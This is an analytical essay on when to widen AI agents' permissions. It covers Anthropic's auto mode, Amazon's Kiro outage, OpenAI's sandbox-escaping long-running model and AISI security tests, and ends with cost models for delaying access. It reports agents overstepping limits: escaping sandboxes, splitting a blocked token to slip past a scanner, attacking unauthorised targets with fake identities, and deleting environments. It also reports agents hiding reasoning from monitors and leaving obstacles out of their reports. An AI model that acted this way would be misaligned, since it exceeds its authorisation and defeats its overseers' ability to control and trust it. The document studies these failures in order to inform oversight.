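Anthropic had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and the results generally favoured auto mode. That standard is low, because Anthropic's testers stopped few dangerous commands, but it is fair for a default, which mostly affects people who never change their settings.

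Anthropic doesn't break its published results down by users' experience, though. Until August, most people using auto mode outside Anthropic had chosen it themselves or worked for a company that had. The new default added people who hadn't chosen it, including beginners. If beginners write vaguer requests, the reviewer will probably do worse for them, as the test by Ji and colleagues suggests.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped when its own staff were using it. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete the training jobs running there. These catches are valuable, but we can't calculate a catch rate from them without a count of the harmful actions that the reviewer missed over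 the same period. The post also reports that auto mode users at companies that had adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests, which is a reason to want the permission but not evidence about whether it is safe.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same plans. This step has the least published support. Anthropic says that its findings helped it strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in the post cover only Claude Code. Mistakes outside coding can be harder to undo, because a sent email can't be taken back the way a programmer can usually recover an earlier version of a file. The independent tests with hijacking text included browser tasks, but they used a connection built by the testers and left out the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension. The tests therefore didn't measure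 the finished product, which may be safer than they suggest.

Some enthusiastic users of auto mode still check what the agent sends to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to checking each review before it goes out.

In August, Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for enterprise customers within about a month. In the October update, Anthropic still described this as a future change and promised to email administrators beforehand. It gives no reason for the delay. Companies can use the time to test the reviewer on their own work, and administrators can turn auto mode off entirely.

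Anthropic has kept advising people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice fits the evidence, but it works only if users recognise such a change and switch modes in time. Anthropic also doesn't say in its post what miss rate or number of incidents would lead it to restore manual approval as the default.

### Amazon's review after the Kiro outage

In December 2025, a fault interrupted a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

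Amazon disputed this in a public reply. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. It also said the fault affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Excessive access explains why the agent was able to make a deletion, but not why it would choose to. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which fits its diagnosis because the rule covers engineers with too much access whether or not they are using an agent. How much the review helps will depend on how carefully colleagues check before approving.

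### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited, monitored trial in which employees used a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model began to misbehave in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI withdrew the employees' access to it.

Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one run, its instructions were to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions for participants to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub.

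In another run, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when the program ran. A reviewer that judges one action at a time might allow each of these steps.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of each session and added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the rest to be low in severity.

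The replay was a sensible test before returning the model to limited use, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught, and the model may not have misbehaved the same way in the replay. Even if the safeguards had stopped 20 serious actions out of 20, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 14%.

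The rating of one miss as minor is also debatable. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. Someone deciding on permissions should grade the command by what it would have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It deliberately made the first safeguards cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Starting strict and loosening later is safer because a false alarm does much less harm than another escape.

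### The September pause

Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI cut permissions across its research systems. It paused work in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company later opened a more restricted way to run code and assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Staff were also expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false.

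A month later, OpenAI missed that deadline by a wide margin. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

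OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would resume them only after more red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system, and confirmation that it had closed the gap. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI could justify the pause without a failure rate because a single run had disproved an assumption in its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. The assumption was that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The messages to the chatbot did little obvious harm, but any other run that relied on the same assumption had also lost part of its justification.

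OpenAI resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only six days. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as AI develops.

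When OpenAI restarted training, it gave the models less access than before. They now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that these agents escaped from virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a way to pass messages to one another through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and made such tests part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed.

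METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

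By November, OpenAI had also built a faster way to withdraw permission. Its Control Room system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports. In September, it took two and a half hours. Before producing an answer, the software that runs a model checks with Control Room whether the task may continue. If Control Room breaks down, the task may not continue, which is another case of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

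OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that in the second stage employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack and internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on real-time monitoring and on training the model to behave as intended. Both protections fell short during the trial of the long-running model, and OpenAI has since strengthened them.

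The requirements are still being developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration and presents its guidelines as an early version. OpenAI also hasn't specified when training may use the live internet again. It will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those improvements. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether a decision to restore access follows from new evidence.

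## Granting permission on the strength of expected improvement

A company that widens permissions only after testing is often behind. By the time an agent has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, its developer may have released a better one, and staff have spent months checking work that hardly needed it. The alternative is to grant now the access that the next model will deserve. In its strongest form, the argument for doing this has four premises:

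1. Models will soon be much more capable than they are today.
2. They will also become more reliable at the actions the permission covers.
3. This will happen before the wider permission does serious harm.
4. Limits built for today's model cost more than they save, since the company has to build them, work around them and then remove them.

If all four are true, waiting wastes money. There is some evidence for each, but the argument holds only if all of them are true at once. If the current model deletes a company's database in March, a better model released in June will not help that company.

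### Boris Cherny's advice to founders

"We build for the model six months from now," said Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code at Anthropic. He was speaking in *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026), an episode of The Light Cone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Cherny was talking about product design, not permissions. He advised founders to build for things the model does badly today but will later do well, because otherwise a competitor who built for the next model will overtake them. He was also sceptical of scaffolding, the software engineers put around a model to improve its results. In his experience, it improves performance by perhaps 10% to 20%, and then the next model wipes out the gain. He told founders to assume that any scaffolding is technical debt, work that somebody will have to undo later.

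A founder who builds a product around expected model improvements too early will have a product that works badly for a few months. The risk is to the founder's own business, and the next model may well fix the problem. But if a company grants an AI agent a permission too early, the loss may fall on a customer or colleague, and a later model won't undo damage such as a deleted file.

Cherny described one decision that affected oversight, and he based it on the current model. Claude Code used to name every file the agent read, and his team replaced the names with a count of files. He said they couldn't have shipped this six months earlier, because the model still read the wrong thing fairly often and the user had to catch it. Anthropic's staff tried the change for a month before release. Users still objected, so the team added a setting that restores the details and kept revising it as complaints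 continued.

He also mentioned that Anthropic's agent for non-technical users runs all its code in a virtual machine, with protections against deletion. A company can design for a future model while still restricting the one it currently ships.

### More capable agents can do more damage

There is strong evidence that models are rapidly becoming more capable. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from just over two hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in under a year, although METR revised its tasks in between. GPT-6 Astra has since finished tasks that take a person about a week.

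The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar jump in hacking ability. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses, and asked agents to take control of the network's research systems without giving them a login. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

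Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve this test, so anyone who planned for slow progress was also wrong.

These results have limits. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router also let the agents disguise outside connections as internal ones. METR's estimates are least certain for the longest time horizons, and the agents did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Still, further large gains on well-defined technical work seem likely.

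But greater capability also makes a given permission more dangerous. An agent that can find a mistake in a router's setup and build its own tools to exploit it can do more with the same network connection than its predecessor could. If a new model takes harmful actions half as often but each one does twice the damage, the expected loss is the same. A company that grants access now for the sake of a future model should therefore consider how much damage that model could do with it if it misbehaves.

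### Two ways to extend the same trend

Suppose an agent succeeded in 80% of its tasks last year and 90% this year. Those results fit two different forecasts exactly. If its success rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a year, it will succeed in every task next year. If its failure rate keeps halving each year, it will succeed in 95% of tasks next year and take more than six years to reach 99.9%.

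In their letter to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, researchers at Princeton University accept that extrapolating current results in a straight line might give 99.9% to 99.999% reliability within a few years. They call that implausible without research aimed at reliability, because the last percentage points of failure are exponentially harder to remove.

The letter gives no measurement of that difficulty, and the claim may be too pessimistic. If the failure rate halves every four months, each additional nine (from 99% to 99.9%, for instance) takes the same time, about 13 months. Nobody knows whether the halving time stays constant as failures become rarer. Developers may first remove the common failures, which are easy to find and train away, leaving those that occur in odd situations rarely seen in tests. Rarer failures also take many more trials to measure.

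Results from the Princeton dashboard partly support the claim that reliability rises with capability. The least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of its tasks, while the most accurate did so in about 1%, still ten times the 1 in 1,000 that a cautious company might require for refunds. Other kinds of reliability improved less. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA's open-ended questions.

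Rule-following and calibration have improved noticeably, while consistency and discrimination have not. The Princeton researchers think this difference comes from what developers train for, which suggests that developers worked on the first two. If so, a forecast for a particular permission should depend on whether the developer is working on the relevant kind of failure, rather than on the general trend in capability.

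Targeted work can quickly make models harder to hijack. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of planted instructions that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an eighteenfold drop in the failure rate. OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker and used the same attacker family for this test, so other attacks may succeed more often. Anthropic has also reported progress. Willison quotes Cherny calling Claude Opus 5 the company's least hijackable model yet.

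### Newer models and authorised scope

For permissions, the most relevant measure of reliability is whether an agent stays within what the user authorised. OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra does this far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

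AISI found the opposite in a different setting. It gave agents a simulated security test and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) on targets they had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

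AISI had switched off the software that normally blocks such attacks, so the 29.2% rate does not apply to the public product. The agent may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack, so some of the increase probably reflects greater skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on long hacking scenarios. GPT-5.5 may have had the same tendencies without the ability to act on them.

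That explanation does little to reassure the owner of the software under attack. If an older agent's harmful actions fail because the agent is incompetent, its record makes a more capable agent look safer than it will be.

In Astra's favour, it often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, but a company usually widens permissions so that no person has to be there to answer. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

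OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because they come from different tasks. A team that wants its agent to edit code unattended should probably give more weight to OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks, though the company has an interest in the result. AISI's results give more reason for worry to a team considering open internet access for its agent. In a September update to its system card, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

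In another set of AISI tests, rule-breaking hardly changed between models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The first rate is based on 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the three rates are too close to show a trend.

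### The model that didn't arrive

After GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, anyone planning for the next version was planning for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held that version back later in the month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling the user what kind of work it had done. GPT-6.1 was not necessarily worse than GPT-6, because OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents. Either way, a company that had already widened its agents' permissions in anticipation of GPT-6.1 would have had to keep running the old model with the new access.

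GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But according to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so a supervisor who relied on those reports would know less about what had gone wrong.

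Between September and November, OpenAI's best public model became noticeably more capable but not noticeably better at staying within bounds. Zvi goes further and argues that flat scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at noticing tests, which makes the tests more misleading. That is possible, and OpenAI did find more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, but those signs don't show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

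Automated oversight may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers asked it to. Those were adversarial tests, so they don't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. But if a new model takes half as many harmful actions and the reviewer misses, say, 22% of them instead of 11%, the same number get through.

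### Failures before the improvement arrives

Even if an agent improves as forecast, the improvement can't prevent harm that occurs before it. Suppose an agent could take 10,000 actions a month on its own, and 1 in 1,000 of them is currently a harmful failure. Suppose the failure rate falls at the start of each month, halving every four months.

| Choice | Actions the agent takes alone in a year | Failures in a year |
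|---|---|---|
| Widen now; the failure rate halves every four months | 120,000 | 55 |
| Wait eight months, then widen; the failure rate halves every four months | 40,000 | 8 |
| Widen now; the agent doesn't improve | 120,000 | 120 |
| Wait eight months, find no improvement and keep the limit | 0 | 0 |

The company gives the agent its new freedom when the agent is least reliable, so about 31 of the 55 failures happen in the first four months, before the failure rate has halved.

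However, waiting costs money, because people have to handle 80,000 actions that the agent could have taken alone. If each action needs a two-minute review that costs an extra $2, the company spends $160,000 to avoid 47 failures, or about $3,400 per failure. That is worth paying to prevent a $50,000 deletion but not a $50 refund.

The forecast affects this choice only if a failure costs between $2,000 and $3,400. If the agent didn't improve, it would fail 80 times in those eight months, and waiting would cost $2,000 for each failure avoided. So if a failure costs less than $2,000, the company should widen the agent's permissions now even if the agent never improves. If a failure costs more than $3,400, the company should wait even if the forecast is exactly right.

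Even there, the company does better to widen permissions partway through the eight months than at the start or the end. If a failure costs $3,000, for example, each action has an expected loss of $3 at today's failure rate, more than the $2 it saves. After three months the expected loss is about $1.80, which is less than the saving. Widening permissions then leaves the company about $16,000 better off than widening them now and about $35,000 better off than waiting all eight months.

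If an agent's actions this month lose money at its present failure rate, a lower rate next year won't make them profitable. A forecast of improvement can justify widening the agent's permissions early only if the company can't easily revise the decision later, for instance because it has to sign a yearly contract, or if the early work itself makes the agent better. The company can usually get most of that improvement under a low cap.

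These calculations assume that people make no mistakes. If staff made the same harmful error once in 2,000 actions, they would make 40 in eight months, and waiting would avoid only about seven failures in total, at a cost of about $22,000 each. A company should measure its staff's error rate before using an agent's failure rate as a reason to keep people in charge.

The averages also don't show the worst case. If one failure in 100 would ruin the company, widening the permission now carries a 42% chance of ruin within the year, and waiting eight months still carries about 8%. Saving $2 an action doesn't justify either risk, so the agent shouldn't have that permission in any month.

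AISI found failures of this kind when it reviewed 122 of its own evaluation runs in which agents had live internet access. Agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over ten runs. AISI attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and two to a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A refund department would probably take longer to respond, and a better model due in the autumn would not have helped with any of the 19 actions.

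OpenAI knew more about its next models than any customer could, but it still based access on the protections it already had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back a large training run for future versions of Astra after the Hugging Face break-in and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

### What excessive limits cost

The best reply is that limits also do harm. They block useful work and tire the people who approve each step, some of whom turn off the approval prompts altogether. A strict limit that drives people to remove every other check can leave a company less protected than a looser limit they would have accepted.

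Anthropic goes further and argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of agent use, even the longest stretches of independent work, at more than forty minutes, were far shorter than outside evaluations such as METR's would suggest.

Some of this gap arises because METR measures horizons in human working time, while Anthropic measured how long the agent worked. Users who stop an agent well short of its 50% horizon may also want a better than even chance of success. The gap is therefore weak evidence that agents could reliably do more than users let them.

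Anthropic may still be right about many tasks. A company can check by testing its current model, and widen the permission if the results justify it. Anthropic's claim is about present models, so it doesn't support granting permissions that only a later model's results would justify.

The downside of a limit also depends on what kind of limit it is. Cherny's warning about scaffolding applies to software that makes up for a model's weakness, such as a long set of instructions for finding the right file, which a better model wouldn't need. A token that can change web domains but can't delete storage volumes doesn't make up for a weakness, because even an agent that manages domains perfectly has no need to delete volumes. The narrower token also takes only minutes to create if the service offers one.

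Claude Code's Plan Mode lets users both catch the model's mistakes and clarify what they want. Cherny said it only adds a sentence asking the model not to write code yet. He started about 80% of his own sessions in it and thought it "probably has a limited lifespan". Six months later, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of plans. A better model will presumably write fewer bad plans, but if a request has two reasonable readings, the user still has to choose between them.

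Some checks become a waste of money. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance software company Ramp, said in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that his team changes what its automated code reviewers look for, because newer models stop making certain kinds of mistake. A team has good reason to drop a check when the mistakes it catches have already stopped.

### Building ahead without granting ahead

Ramp's engineers agree with Cherny. Rahul Sengottuvelu, its chief technology officer, said they try to build for the models that will come three to six months later, since a product built for today's model may be out of date when it ships. If an agent can't yet do something, his advice is to "just ship it and wait".

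Yet Ramp doesn't hand out access on the same basis. Sengottuvelu told Cherny that the agents get read-only keys to the company's data services, and Ray added that the company relies on least privilege and hard controls. To try out one large piece of code written by a new model, Sengottuvelu chose part of the testing system, away from the product. He ran the code in shadow alongside the existing version for several weeks and compared the results. He looks for cases where he knows the worst that could happen and the effects are tightly contained.

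He also said that having many layers of defence lets Ramp move faster and give its agents more access. If he is right, some limits make up for what they restrict by making wider permissions safe enough to grant. The interview is marketing for Anthropic and includes no failure rates, so it shows that a company can work this way but not how well the approach works.

A refund agent's engineers could prepare in the same way for the model they will have in six months. They might store the cap as a setting for each type of refund, so that a manager can change it from £20 to £50 in a minute. They can write the tool for issuing large refunds now but leave it disabled, and keep test requests ready to run on the day a new model comes out. If that model passes, the company widens the permission that week and loses little by having waited.

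The company also has to be able to lower the setting again, which is easy to forget. It can restore the £20 limit as quickly as it removed it if the cap is set in one place and the old approval screen still works, but not if the engineers deleted the screen because they expected never to need it again.

### When the forecast is wrong

Even unusually well-informed people expect some changes in AI too early and others too late. Cherny predicted in May 2025 that programmers would soon be able to do without their usual editing software, and by the following February he had uninstalled his. But he also said that a year earlier he would have expected something to replace Claude Code's text-only terminal within three months. It was still there, and he concluded that he was probably the wrong person to forecast its end. AISI expected its hardest test to last much longer than it did.

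Widening an agent's permissions too early can do more harm than widening them too late. If a company waits and the model improves sooner than expected, the company finds out at the next test and has missed some weeks of savings. If it widens permissions early and the improvement doesn't come, it has to deal with the extra failures and may no longer be able to supervise the agent.

The first problem is that the company may lose its reviewers. Reviewing 10,000 actions a month at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, or two full-time jobs. A company that expects the agent to need no review will reasonably move those two people to other work. If the agent still fails once in 1,000 actions, and replacing and training the reviewers takes three months, the agent will cause about 30 more failures in that time unless the company stops it. Stopping it may also be hard, because customers will have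 come to expect instant refunds and nobody will be left to issue them by hand.

The loss of skill is harder to notice. Cherny said he had probably forgotten most of his Git commands because Claude Code had been running them for so long. Bainbridge warned about this decline. Cherny can presumably look the commands up, but a reviewer with two minutes to judge a deletion may not have time to look up what they have forgotten.

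Tools decay in the same way. Engineers stop updating an approval screen that nobody uses, and after a few changes to the payment system it may show the wrong account or fail to load. Logs that no one reads can stop recording an important field unnoticed.

A company can guard against this fairly cheaply by continuing to send people a random sample of actions after it widens a permission. Reviewing 5% of the 10,000 actions takes about 17 hours a month and costs $1,000. These reviews keep the screen working and a few people in practice, and they give the company a running estimate of the agent's failure rate to compare with the forecast.
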